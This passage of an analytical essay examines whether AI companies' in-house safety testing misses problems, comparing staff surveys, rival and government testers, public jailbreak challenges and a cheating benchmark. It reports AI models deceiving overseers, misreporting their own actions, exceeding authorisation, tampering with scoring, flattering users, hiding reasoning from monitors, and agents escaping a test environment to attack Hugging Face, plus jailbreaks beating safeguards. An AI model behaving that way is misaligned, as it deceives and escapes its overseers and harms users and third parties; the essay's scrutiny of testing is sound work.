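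Real work, such as fixing an employee's bug, also gives a model less reason to treat the task as a test. This helps with a growing problem in artificial testing, because models can sometimes detect that they are being tested and may behave better as a result. Anthropic's August risk report lists among its limitations the possibility that models detect tests more often than the company believes.

None of this helps unless employees recognise what they see and report it. Anthropic's staff can report odd behaviour through the software itself or in dedicated Slack channels. But Anthropic acknowledged in February that it had made only a modest effort to find out how reliable these reports were, and that it was not confident of hearing about every important kind of problem. In the example of the 100,000 sessions, if employees reported one in ten cases, the company would have about a 63% chance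 of hearing of at least one. Impressions that are hard to put into words are the easiest to lose, such as the feeling some of OpenAI's testers had in 2025 that an update to its GPT-4o model was slightly off.

### Which way the errors run

Employees' enthusiasm makes a model look more capable, which errs on the side of caution in a test for danger. If Anthropic had applied its threshold to the emoji polls, it would have declared the threshold crossed many times over. In a test of whether a model is honest or careful, the same enthusiasm favours release, because an engineer who feels 12 times as fast with the model has good reason to forgive an occasional invented result.

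The survey on Opus 4.6 had five flaws, all of which made the model look less capable or the evidence against danger look stronger. The lowest answer covered everything below 50%, the wording mentioned abilities that nobody expected, the company queried only the alarming replies, it counted a missing answer as a no, and its report dropped the word "modest". If each flaw had been an independent accident, equally likely to go either way, the chance of all five pointing towards safety would have been one in 32. That figure overstates the evidence of bias, because METR was looking for weaknesses in an argument that the risk was low and had less reason to list flaws that made the risk look higher. The pattern could also arise without intent, since people who design a survey to rule something out will naturally think harder about false alarms than about false reassurance.

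Nobody has measured how far enthusiasm for AI raised the 16 answers or how far the survey's design lowered them, so we can't tell whether the two effects cancelled out. Anthropic could reasonably argue that if its employees overrate AI, as METR's developers did, their view that Opus 4.6 could not replace a junior researcher is more convincing. But METR's developers overestimated how much AI had helped them on tasks they had just finished, while Anthropic's employees had to forecast what a model could do with tools that did not yet exist. Employees could overrate the help they had already received from AI and still underestimate what it could do with those tools.

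The employees' productivity estimates and forecasts came from the same people in the same survey, so dismissing the estimates as wishful while accepting the forecasts at face value would be inconsistent. An answer deserves more weight when it goes against the pressures on the person giving it. By that standard, the most informative replies in Anthropic's survey may have been the five that the company queried. The question concerned abilities that Anthropic did not expect to see, yet those five employees declined to call them unlikely. They may have misunderstood the threshold, as Anthropic concluded, but the other 11, whom nobody queried, could have misunderstood it too.

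## Do outsiders find problems that a company's own testers missed?

A staff survey can't identify problems that the staff overlooked. That requires comparing their test results with someone else's on the same system. Such comparisons exist for AI models, although hardly anyone made them for this purpose. The results depend heavily on how much of the test is left to the tester's judgment.

### Scores on a fixed test

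Developers' figures hold up well on tests that require almost no judgement. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested one leading model from each of eight developers on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. It then compared its scores with the published ones. Seven of the published scores came from the developers, and the eighth, for a Mistral model, came from an outside evaluator whose result Mistral had endorsed.

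None of the eight published scores differed significantly from Epoch's. OpenAI had reported 85.7% for GPT-5, and Epoch measured 84.5%. The gap was larger for Meta, which had reported 69.8% where Epoch measured 67%. Epoch concludes that developers rarely overestimate their scores systematically.

The data don't rule out a slight upward bias in the developers' scores. Six of the seven developers reported a higher score than Epoch did, and the average difference was 1.1 percentage points, or about two questions out of 198. If each developer were equally likely to score above or below Epoch, six or more of the seven would score above it about 6% of the time. Epoch's scores have standard errors of roughly two to three points, so its method would have missed a discrepancy smaller than about four to six points. A one-point advantage could easily have an innocent explanation, since developers know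 which settings suit their models.

Anyone can rerun GPQA Diamond, so a developer that invented a score would probably be caught. Developers don't face that risk with the many tests in a system card that are private. Because Epoch used the same questions as the developers, it could catch errors in counting and reporting, but not a badly chosen test or a score that wouldn't hold up on new material. The Michigan researchers checked whether the performance of Epic's sepsis model held up on their own patients, and they found a large gap between Epic's results and theirs.

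On a science exam, developers want a high score. On a test of dangerous abilities, a low score is more convenient, and outsiders have sometimes got much higher ones. A 2025 blog post, *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, gives several examples. Anthropic scored two versions of its Claude Sonnet model at 0.21 and 0.24 on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. METR had already got 0.51 from the older version. The gap between the two testers was ten times the gap between the two models, although Anthropic noted that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with a better setup, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. (The model still wasn't dangerous, but Meta's tests had not shown that.)

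Such differences come from elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. A tester can give the model better tools, fix its formatting mistakes or allow it more attempts. Google DeepMind raised its own score on an AI research test from about 0.15 to about 0.72 by recalculating it to allow several attempts. Extra attempts can make this much difference because a model that passes a task in 15% of attempts will pass at least once in eight independent attempts about 73% of the time.

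The examples are consistent with developers trying harder when they want a high score, but haste could also explain them. Poor elicitation nearly always makes a model look weaker, so a neutral but hurried tester would err in the same direction as a biased one. The post's author also describes the examples as cherry-picked, and an outsider who got a lower score than the developer would have had little to report.

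### Rivals test each other

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results in August. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards outside the models so that the tests could run.

OpenAI (2025) compared Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with four of its own models. The Claude models were best at following an operator's instructions when a user tried to talk them out of it, slightly ahead of OpenAI's o3. They resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, less well than o3 and o4-mini. On questions meant to provoke invented facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered more questions and invented more facts. In tests for scheming, o3 and Sonnet 4 misbehaved least.

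Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that o3 also behaved most robustly in Anthropic's tests, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini cooperated more readily with misuse. The Claude models were more cautious but often flattered users and sometimes confirmed their delusions, according to Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*. Neither company's models seemed seriously misaligned.

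OpenAI and Anthropic each had a commercial reason to make the other look bad, yet each published results in which the other's model beat its own. OpenAI also corrected a result in Claude's favour. After allowing for its automatic grader's mistakes in one jailbreak scenario, it found that Claude did about as well as o3. Rivals can apparently test each other fairly, at least when both have agreed to publish. The agreement may also have made them gentler, since each knew that the other was writing a report about it.

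A more serious weakness is that OpenAI had built its tests around its own models. Its red-teamers found the prompts for the test of conflicting instructions by attacking particular OpenAI models, and OpenAI then used the same prompts on Claude. Claude's high score may only mean that it has different weak points, as OpenAI acknowledged. Even a skilled rival has to learn an unfamiliar system, and OpenAI said that the comparison was inexact because it knew its own models better and had a different level of access to them.

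A company's own habits may also shape what it counts as a fault. OpenAI wrote that Claude's refusals showed it was aware of its uncertainty but made it less useful. A company whose own models refuse often might have described the same trade-off, just as correctly, by stressing how much the other company's models made up.

It isn't clear that either company learned of a flaw its staff had missed. OpenAI wrote that it had seen similar results internally and that the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched problems it was already working on, but it wrote this after seeing Anthropic's results. OpenAI did credit Anthropic with testing its models in situations outside its usual priorities, including conversations about spirituality and cases where a model might act as a whistleblower. Anthropic similarly wrote, in a passage VentureBeat quoted, that there are too many test ideas for any single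 team to explore alone. Both companies were describing a shortage of people and ideas, which they would have even if every employee were impartial.

The two companies do not seem to have published a second exchange. Soon after the tests, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's special access in a dispute over its terms of use. The nearest successor, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), tested models from six developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, and described models that sabotaged code or assisted fraud. Two of the five researchers work at Anthropic and one at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Testing your own model beside your competitors' is better than testing it alone, but this comparison was one-sided. Without tests of Claude by the other developers, readers can't tell whether the researchers were lenient toward it.

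### Breaking a safeguard

Security tests come closer to showing what a company missed, because anyone can confirm that an attack works. The clearest series of tests involves Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a safeguard in which separate AI models screen what users ask and what Claude answers. It is mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which work on many forbidden questions instead of just one.

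Anthropic first tested an early version of its safeguard through a bug bounty, a scheme that pays people for the flaws they report. The invited testers spent more than 3,000 hours attacking it and found no universal jailbreak. Anthropic then tested an updated version with 10,000 machine-written attacks, of which 86% succeeded without the safeguard and 4.4% with it. In February 2025, Anthropic opened the newer version to the public. The safeguard held for five days. By the end, 339 people had made over 300,000 attempts, four had passed all eight levels, and one had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the winners $55,000.

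The invited testers were outsiders too, so the series doesn't compare staff with outsiders. It does show how much a result can depend on who happens to take part. Only 1.2% of the public participants passed every level. If you drew 100 testers at random from the same group, there would be about a 25% chance of getting none of those who passed. The comparison between invited testers and the public is also flawed, because the newer version may have been easier to beat. The early version had blocked many harmless questions, and Anthropic made the newer one less strict.

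Finding no successful attacks in 3,000 hours was also weaker evidence than it sounds. If successful attacks come at a constant rate, that result rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about one per 1,000 hours. Attackers of a popular product can together put in 1,000 hours very quickly. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper by Anthropic's staff on the successor to this safeguard, reports more than 1,700 hours of attacks, none of which got detailed answers to all eight target questions. By the same calculation, the rate of full breaks could still be as high as about one per 570 hours.

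Anthropic deserves credit for its candour in this series, since it published the result of a challenge it had organised itself, in which participants beat its safeguard. But the automated score was a poor guide to what the public would find, because an average over 10,000 machine-written prompts is a poor measure of the best attack a determined person can devise.

Government testers have also found flaws in products that companies had already tested. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. In some circumstances, a skilled attacker could have taken control of the computers the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. CAISI's demonstration attack worked about half the time.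 OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

By OpenAI's account, CAISI's team at first thought the flaws it had found were harmless because other protections stood in the way, and discovered the danger only after further analysis. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* instead attributes this mistake to OpenAI's engineers. CAISI's team needed expertise in both ordinary computer security and AI to see how the flaws could be used.

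UK AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse from May 2025 until GPT-5 came out in August. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, which led OpenAI to change the product, how it enforced its policies and how it trained its safeguards. OpenAI also mentions more than 5,000 hours of other testing, by staff and outsiders, in three campaigns. It doesn't say how many flaws that testing found, so it is unclear how much UK AISI's reports added. Some of the weaknesses UK AISI found were in prototypes, and OpenAI's staff might have fixed them before release anyway.

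The institute had advantages that ordinary attackers lack. OpenAI gave it access to unreleased safeguards, versions of the models without certain guardrails, and the reasoning of the AI monitors it was trying to evade. OpenAI also turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts. VentureBeat reported that a third outside group, FAR.AI, found three partial vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent in 40 hours of testing. Because the groups had different amounts of time and access, these counts are not a fair comparison of their skill.

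Both institutes also tested several versions of Constitutional Classifiers before Anthropic deployed them with Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. CyberScoop reported that the institutes found a universal jailbreak so serious that Anthropic restructured the safeguard instead of patching it. Anthropic's staff had already seen the results of the bug bounty and the public challenge, so they presumably had good reason to look for another such flaw.

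### Three weeks inside Anthropic

Staff should know their company's internal systems best, and few outsiders ever see those systems. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems and reports that it found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

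This is probably the best single piece of evidence that outsiders can find problems that staff have missed. The tester worked alone in an area Anthropic knows well and found flaws that were new to the company in only about 15 working days. If the company's staff had already searched thoroughly, a newcomer should have struggled to find anything.

The pilot is much weaker evidence about why Anthropic's staff had missed the flaws. They may have trusted a system that they or their colleagues had built, or perhaps none of them had ever had three uninterrupted weeks to attack it. To test which explanation was right, Anthropic could have given an employee from another team the same three weeks, instructions and access. If that employee had found much the same weaknesses, the problem would have been a lack of time. The pilot also covered only part of the monitoring, and Charnock and colleagues themselves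 want such assessments to become routine.

### One test for every developer

Most outside tests cover one company's product, in conditions the company helped to set. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which applies the same tests to models from many developers. Gray Swan writes the tests, keeps the questions private so that developers can't train on them, and says it publishes every result. Publishing every result prevents a developer from improving its record by leaving out the tests that went badly.

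One of the tracker's 17 benchmarks measures how often an AI agent cheats on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. An agent counts as cheating if it tampers with the scoring, reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary. In one run, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest rates.

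Developers have not published scores on this test that are comparable with Gray Swan's. Their published figures measure other things. Anthropic's count of workarounds by Mythos 5.1, fewer than one in 10,000 completions, came mostly from routine work, and a single task can involve many completions. Gray Swan gives an agent an opportunity to cheat and counts whole runs. Anthropic's method could therefore produce a rate of one in 10,000 and Gray Swan's a rate of several per cent without either company having made a mistake.

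Outside testers don't agree on how to measure cheating either. In its July 2026 study, UK AISI defined cheating as any step that goes outside a task's scope or breaks an explicit rule. It searched the records with an AI monitor that misses some cases, so it treats its results as lower bounds. A developer's figure can differ from an outsider's simply because the two define or detect cheating differently.

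The tracker would be more informative about developers' own judgement if developers wrote down the score they expected before Gray Swan tested each new model. If they regularly predicted less cheating than Gray Swan found, they would be overrating their own models. This would take little effort, and nobody would have to reveal the private questions.

Gray Swan also runs public contests, in which the models are unlabelled and successful attackers can win prizes. From 16 to 27 November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break 26 models, and 157,308 attempts (2.8%) succeeded. Only 1,179 people, about one in four, succeeded at least once, though many of the others may have given up after a few tries. A random group of four contestants would have had about a 30% chance of including nobody who succeeded.

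GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest model to break, with 0.3% of attempts succeeding. At that rate, 1,000 independent attempts would still have a 95% chance of producing at least one break. An in-house team of a few dozen people can't make as many attempts as a crowd that makes millions, however good its members are. Like the contest, though, the team could remove the labels so that testers don't know whose model they are attacking.

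### Who looks first, and who gets to publish

Some differences between staff and outsiders make staff seem to miss more than they do. The most important is that staff look first, so outsiders can't find the flaws that staff have already fixed. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, and staff find and fix 90 of them before release. Outsiders then find five of the remaining ten. Staff did miss those five, but they found 18 times as many flaws as outsiders did, and a larger share of the flaws present when they looked (90% against 50%).

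Outsiders who test a system later also have newer tools and can read about earlier attacks. There may be far more of them, as in the public challenges. Being paid for each finding gives them a reason to keep looking when a salaried employee would move on to the next task. It may also give them a reason to split one flaw into several reports or exaggerate its severity.

Publication skews the record further. An outside team that finds nothing has little to announce, and a company is most willing to describe a flaw after fixing it. The accounts of the government institutes' work, for example, list discoveries, repairs and thanks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of outside tests that use private information. It also warns that public information rarely shows whether anyone softened or withheld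 negative findings. The published cases therefore leave out searches that found nothing, which makes outsiders look more effective than they are. They also leave out flaws that a company hasn't fixed or doesn't want to discuss, which makes staff look better.

Deeper access should help a company's staff find more problems, but outsiders' lack of it can also hide the staff's mistakes. An outsider with a few days and only public access to the system will miss flaws that an equally skilled employee would find, and the company can then cite the outsider's clean report in support of its own.

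### What a fair comparison would need

For a fair comparison, company testers and outsiders would have to test the same frozen version of a system, before anyone repaired it, with the same time, access and pay. Neither group should see the other's findings, and someone from neither group should decide which reports describe real flaws and which are duplicates. All the results would have to be published, including those from tests that found nothing.

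The overlap between the two lists would then give an estimate of how much staff miss. Ecologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake:

staff sensitivity ≈ flaws found by both groups / flaws found by outsiders

If outsiders find 20 flaws and staff independently found 15 of the same ones, staff catch about 75% of all flaws. If staff found 40 in total, the system probably has about 53 (40 / 0.75). Together the groups found 45, so about eight are still undiscovered. This estimate assumes that a flaw found by one group is no more likely than any other flaw to be found by the other group. Some flaws are easy for everyone to find, which inflates the overlap and makes staff look more thorough than they are. But if staff fix everything they find before outsiders start, the overlap is zero and the estimated share of flaws that staff catch is also zero,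 even for an excellent team.

Staff with a low sensitivity might be biased, but they might also be too few, too rushed or too similar in background. The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic suggests a better design, in which two companies' teams test both companies' models with the same instructions. Suppose that company A's team finds 12 flaws in its own model and 20 in B's, while B's team finds 18 in A's model and 14 in its own. Each team has found 32 in total, so neither is more skilled overall, and the two models seem to be about equally flawed. But each team has found six fewer flaws in its own model than the other team found there. If the two teams had the same time and neither had repaired its model beforehand, a shortage of people would not explain that pattern, because it would have reduced a team's count on both models.

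Testers' familiarity with their own company's model makes the result harder to interpret. Knowing the model well should help them find more flaws, so finding fewer than the visitors would be more suspicious. But people who use a system every day can also stop noticing its oddities, even if they have no wish to protect it. The companies could separate habit from loyalty by adding employees who had never used their own company's model. If these newcomers still found fewer flaws in it than the visitors did, loyalty or fear of the consequences would be a more likely explanation than habit.

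Nobody has published such an experiment. In the existing cases, a lack of people, time or varied expertise explains the missed flaws at least as well as bias does. One person out of 339 found the universal jailbreak, CAISI needed specialists from two fields, and OpenAI valued Anthropic's tests partly because they covered unfamiliar situations. The tests of dangerous abilities are harder to explain this way, because developers had the staff to get better performance from their models and a reason to be satisfied with a low score.

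A shortage of testers or time can itself result from bias, however. Managers decide how many people attack a system and for how long, and they may be slow to fund a search when finding flaws would delay a launch. Even if every tester on the resulting small team were fair, the team would still miss flaws that a larger one would have found. Detecting this bias would require examining how the company divides its testing hours and whether it stops sooner when early results are reassuring than when they are bad, because comparing testers with one another can't reveal it.

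## What happens inside a company to an unwelcome test result?

A company can have honest, capable testers and still release a flawed product, because other people decide what to do with the findings. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, even though some of its own testers had sensed something was wrong. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

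The update combined several changes, each of which had looked like an improvement on its own. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main signal that had kept the model from flattering people.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good, and the small number of ordinary users who tried it seemed to like it. The company also ran safety tests, which mostly covered harm by malicious users, but it had no release test for flattery. In-house experts talked to the model in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks", and some thought it felt slightly off. Nobody explicitly flagged flattery, and some of the experts were more worried about the model's tone and style.

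OpenAI gave the good numbers more weight than the testers' unease. It began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model's behaviour was a problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began moving users back to the previous version, which took about a day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

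Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, thought the company's biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and the user trial over the vibe checks. The user trial was unlikely to catch this flaw because it measured whether people liked the model, and people often like flattery. Users' ratings had probably helped cause the problem in training, so more ratings of the same kind were a poor way to look for it.

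OpenAI's account doesn't include how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine, which makes it hard to judge, even in hindsight, whether the company should have listened to them. Suppose that 10 of every 100 updates are bad, and that testers feel uneasy about 8 of those and about 27 of the 90 good ones. Then only 8 of the 35 updates that worried them, or 23%, would be bad. A company that cancelled all 35 would lose 27 good updates. If it spent another week investigating each of them instead, it could catch most of the bad ones with only a modest delay.

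After the withdrawal, OpenAI committed to treating deception, invented facts and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the user trial looked good. Until then, it had used its tests for deception and invented facts mainly to track progress.

### The model that OpenAI held back

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model was highly deceptive and willing to go beyond the task without checking back. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One tested whether it stayed within what the user had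 authorised, and the other whether it reported its own actions accurately.

The GPT-4o update in 2025 had good scores and a few uneasy testers, whereas GPT-6.1 Astra had bad scores. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised that it would hold back a model because of testers' unease alone. Its decision to shelve Astra doesn't show that it would now do so. A harder test of that promise would be a launch that staff opposed even though the scores looked fine.

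OpenAI had also made its criteria more formal in August 2026, when it overhauled its safety requirements. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* quotes Amelia Glaese, an OpenAI vice president, on new "requirements and expectations for safe development" that vary with the level of risk. A written standard helps a tester with bad news because managers who want to launch anyway have to break or change it, though OpenAI wrote this standard and can change it.

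It is less clear whether different people made the decision. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o launch identifies the decision-makers only as "we". In 2026, the head of safety systems publicly explained the decision, which suggests that safety staff had more influence, although the person who explains a decision didn't necessarily make it.

Public pressure had also grown. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 4 August, a group of state attorneys general (2026) wrote to the company about the attack. On 2 September, the congressman Greg Casar (2026) told OpenAI that its answers to his questions were insufficient, and a week later Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) asked for a list of every incident in which its agents had escaped containment. By late September, OpenAI may have had more to lose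 from releasing a deceptive model than from a delay. By contrast, it had thought the GPT-4o update too minor to announce in advance. Since the evidence, the criteria and the public pressure all changed between the two cases, we can't tell which made the difference.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI credit for the decision, but argues that a private company should not be responsible for deciding whether to release a potentially dangerous product. A company that holds back one model may release the next in similar circumstances, and outsiders may never learn of the second decision. (Drug companies' unpublished trials create the same problem.)

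The attack on Hugging Face is a third case, in which staff saw warning signs but the work continued. This account comes from Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI. In May, a team at OpenAI noticed that agents working on separate tasks were exchanging messages on an improvised message board, but did not understand what this meant. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to a particular evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI repaired it and resumed its hacking tests three days later. The agents then regained access to the internet and attacked Hugging Face.

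Staff can disregard an unwelcome result even if nobody hides it. Blumenthal's letter quotes an OpenAI employee who told *Time* that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while", so staff may have got used to them. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a similar pattern at NASA, where engineers came to accept damage to the seals in the space shuttle's boosters because earlier flights had returned safely. In 1986, a seal failed and the shuttle Challenger broke apart.

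### Three dismissals

In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports both sides. OpenAI accused them of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but gave few details. The researchers accused the company of putting its corporate interests before safety.

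Korbak had been a point of contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said the company told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working on an agreement between companies to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. The researchers' letter said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

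Koch (2026) gives more of the researchers' accounts in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece by supporters of AI whistleblowers. Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive email that was still available to her because of a company IT error, and had reported it within minutes. According to Koch, the dismissals came two days after OpenAI's president signed a White House accord that committed companies to working with an independent auditor or evaluator.

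The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A company has good reasons to protect details of its security and its unreleased models, and OpenAI could have had a sound case against one of the three and a weak case against another. None of these accounts describes a dismissal for reporting a bad test result.

The effect on other employees depends on what they believe happened. *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* (Dent, 2026) also reports the researchers' fear that communications about their dismissals had damaged a culture in which staff could disagree openly about safety. Nobody has measured such an effect, but even a moderate one would matter. In the earlier example, where flaws had to pass through four stages to be reported, 7.9% of clean reports were wrong. If fear cut the share of flaws that pass the last stage from 90% to 60%, that figure would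 rise to about 12%, even if the testers were as skilled and honest as before.

Fear could also weaken outside tests. METR and similar organisations depend on employees to explain the systems and suggest where to look. An employee who isn't sure which conversations the company allows will probably avoid any that might be forbidden, and those may be the most useful.

### Staff who doubt that their models are safe

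Six weeks after the announcement, employees were still talking to journalists. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report, draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Sources also said the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

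The employees' doubts are good evidence that they don't simply echo their employer, since many of them have a financial interest in successful launches. Some told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

It is much weaker evidence about how common these doubts are. "Many" could mean a majority or a few dozen people. Some of the sources may not work at either company, and worried employees have more reason to speak to a journalist than satisfied ones do. The doubts can also partly serve the companies' interests, since a story about models too powerful to release can impress investors. An anonymous survey of all staff would give a better estimate.

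The doubts concern unreleased models, so they don't directly contradict any published system card. They will matter more if the companies decide to release those models and have to describe what staff think of them. A report made up of scores may have no place for an employee's fear of a model, even if she has told a journalist about it.

OpenAI told Mills that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Internal models may have fewer protections than public ones. Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'* that OpenAI had intentionally left safeguards off during the test in which its agents attacked Hugging Face, and that Anthropic's models were running without the monitoring used on public versions when they broke into three companies'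 systems during tests. Shelving a model therefore removes only part of the risk, and leaves almost no one but the company's own staff able to test it.

### Shares worth millions

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, at $83 each. *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026) puts Anthropic employees' combined holdings at $232 billion, or about $44 million for each of some 5,300 people. The average is much higher than the typical holding because at least 400 early employees have $100 million or more. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) cites an estimate that up to 2,800 employees hold more than $10 million. If that is right, the typical employee has roughly $10 million.

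US drug regulators ask about far smaller sums. Under an FDA rule known as 21 CFR Part 54, a company that seeks approval for a drug or medical device must disclose certain financial interests of the researchers who tested it, or certify that they have none. It must disclose:

- shares worth more than $50,000 in a sponsor listed on a stock exchange
- any shares or options in an unlisted sponsor, whatever they are worth
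- payments of more than $25,000 beyond the cost of running the study, such as consulting fees
- any pay that depends on the study's outcome, or a stake in the product itself, such as a patent.

The limits on shares and payments apply during the study and for a year afterwards, and the interests of a researcher's spouse and dependent children count too. A $10 million holding in Anthropic is 200 times the limit for a listed company. Any holding in OpenAI would count, because its shares are not yet listed.

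The rule allows researchers to own shares, but if the FDA thinks an interest raises serious doubts about a study, it can audit the data, ask for further analysis or another study, or refuse to rely on the results. The rule wouldn't have required staff testers to disclose their holdings, because a drug company only has to identify which of its researchers are employees. An employee's stake is obvious, but the thresholds show how small an interest regulators want to know about in everyone else. No comparable US rule covers the people who test AI models.

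If news of a serious flaw lowered the share price by 1%, an employee with $10 million in shares would lose $100,000. But she could lose far more if the company released a dangerous model and faced lawsuits or a ban, so owning shares can also give her a reason to be careful. Her incentive depends partly on when she can sell. Anthropic's employees, other than the founders, could sell up to 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, and they can sell another 35% after the company reports its 2026 earnings. The temptation to keep quiet is probably greatest shortly before such a date, when delaying bad news would benefit sellers most. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which weakens their personal motive, though a higher share price would still give them more to donate.

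Nobody seems to have measured whether AI testers who own more stock in their company report fewer flaws. Some of the staff who spoke to Mills probably held a lot of stock, so owning it doesn't stop everyone from speaking up.

### A committee that sees the results first

Drug companies have a similar conflict of interest when a trial starts to go badly. For large trials with serious outcomes such as death, they usually give the early results to an independent data monitoring committee. Its members include doctors who know the disease, at least one statistician, and sometimes an ethicist or a patient representative. The members don't work for the company or run the trial, and they should have no significant financial interest in its outcome, although the company often appoints and pays them.

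The committee meets at planned intervals to review a separate statistician's comparison of the treatment groups, which the company normally does not see. The company therefore can't change the trial to improve a disappointing result, or argue about a result before the committee has judged it. The trial's plan usually sets out how large a difference would justify stopping early, because repeated checks make a false positive more likely. If a drug has no effect and the committee checks five times at the usual 5% significance level, there is about a 14% chance that at least one check will suggest an effect.

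The committee can recommend stopping a trial if the treatment is harmful, has already clearly worked, or has no realistic chance of working. In December 2006, the committee for a trial of Pfizer's heart drug torcetrapib in about 15,000 patients found that 82 patients taking the drug had died, compared with 51 in the control group. If the drug had made no difference, a gap that large would have arisen only about 1% of the time. Pfizer followed the committee's advice to stop the trial and abandoned the drug, on which it had spent about $800 million.

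A monitoring committee can also object to how a company presents its results. In March 2021, AstraZeneca announced that its COVID-19 vaccine was 79% effective in an American trial. The trial's monitoring committee told the company and US health officials that it was concerned about outdated data in the announcement, and AstraZeneca published a figure of 76% within days. Readers of an AI developer's system card have no such committee to tell them if the developer has chosen flattering numbers.

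Data monitoring committees can usually only advise. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has more formal power. When the board set it up in May 2024, its members included the chief executive, Sam Altman (OpenAI, 2024). After a 90-day review, the company adopted the committee's recommendation to establish independent governance for safety. OpenAI also described the committee's review of its o1 model before launch. The committee now belongs to the board of the nonprofit that oversees the company, and it can require safeguards or halt a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had formally requested a delay twice and had met no resistance.

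The committee is weaker in independence and access to information. Not For Private Gain points out that its members are part-time and that there is no public evidence of staff supporting their oversight. Everyone on the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sits on the company's board. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the warning signs before the attack on Hugging Face. The committee reviews evaluations that the company has already run and seen, whereas a drug trial's committee sees the crucial comparison first. The power to stop a release is of little use to people who hear about a problem too late or only in a softened form. Anthropic's decision on Opus 4.6 was even less independent, because its Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive had the final say.

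### What the law protects and what companies must report

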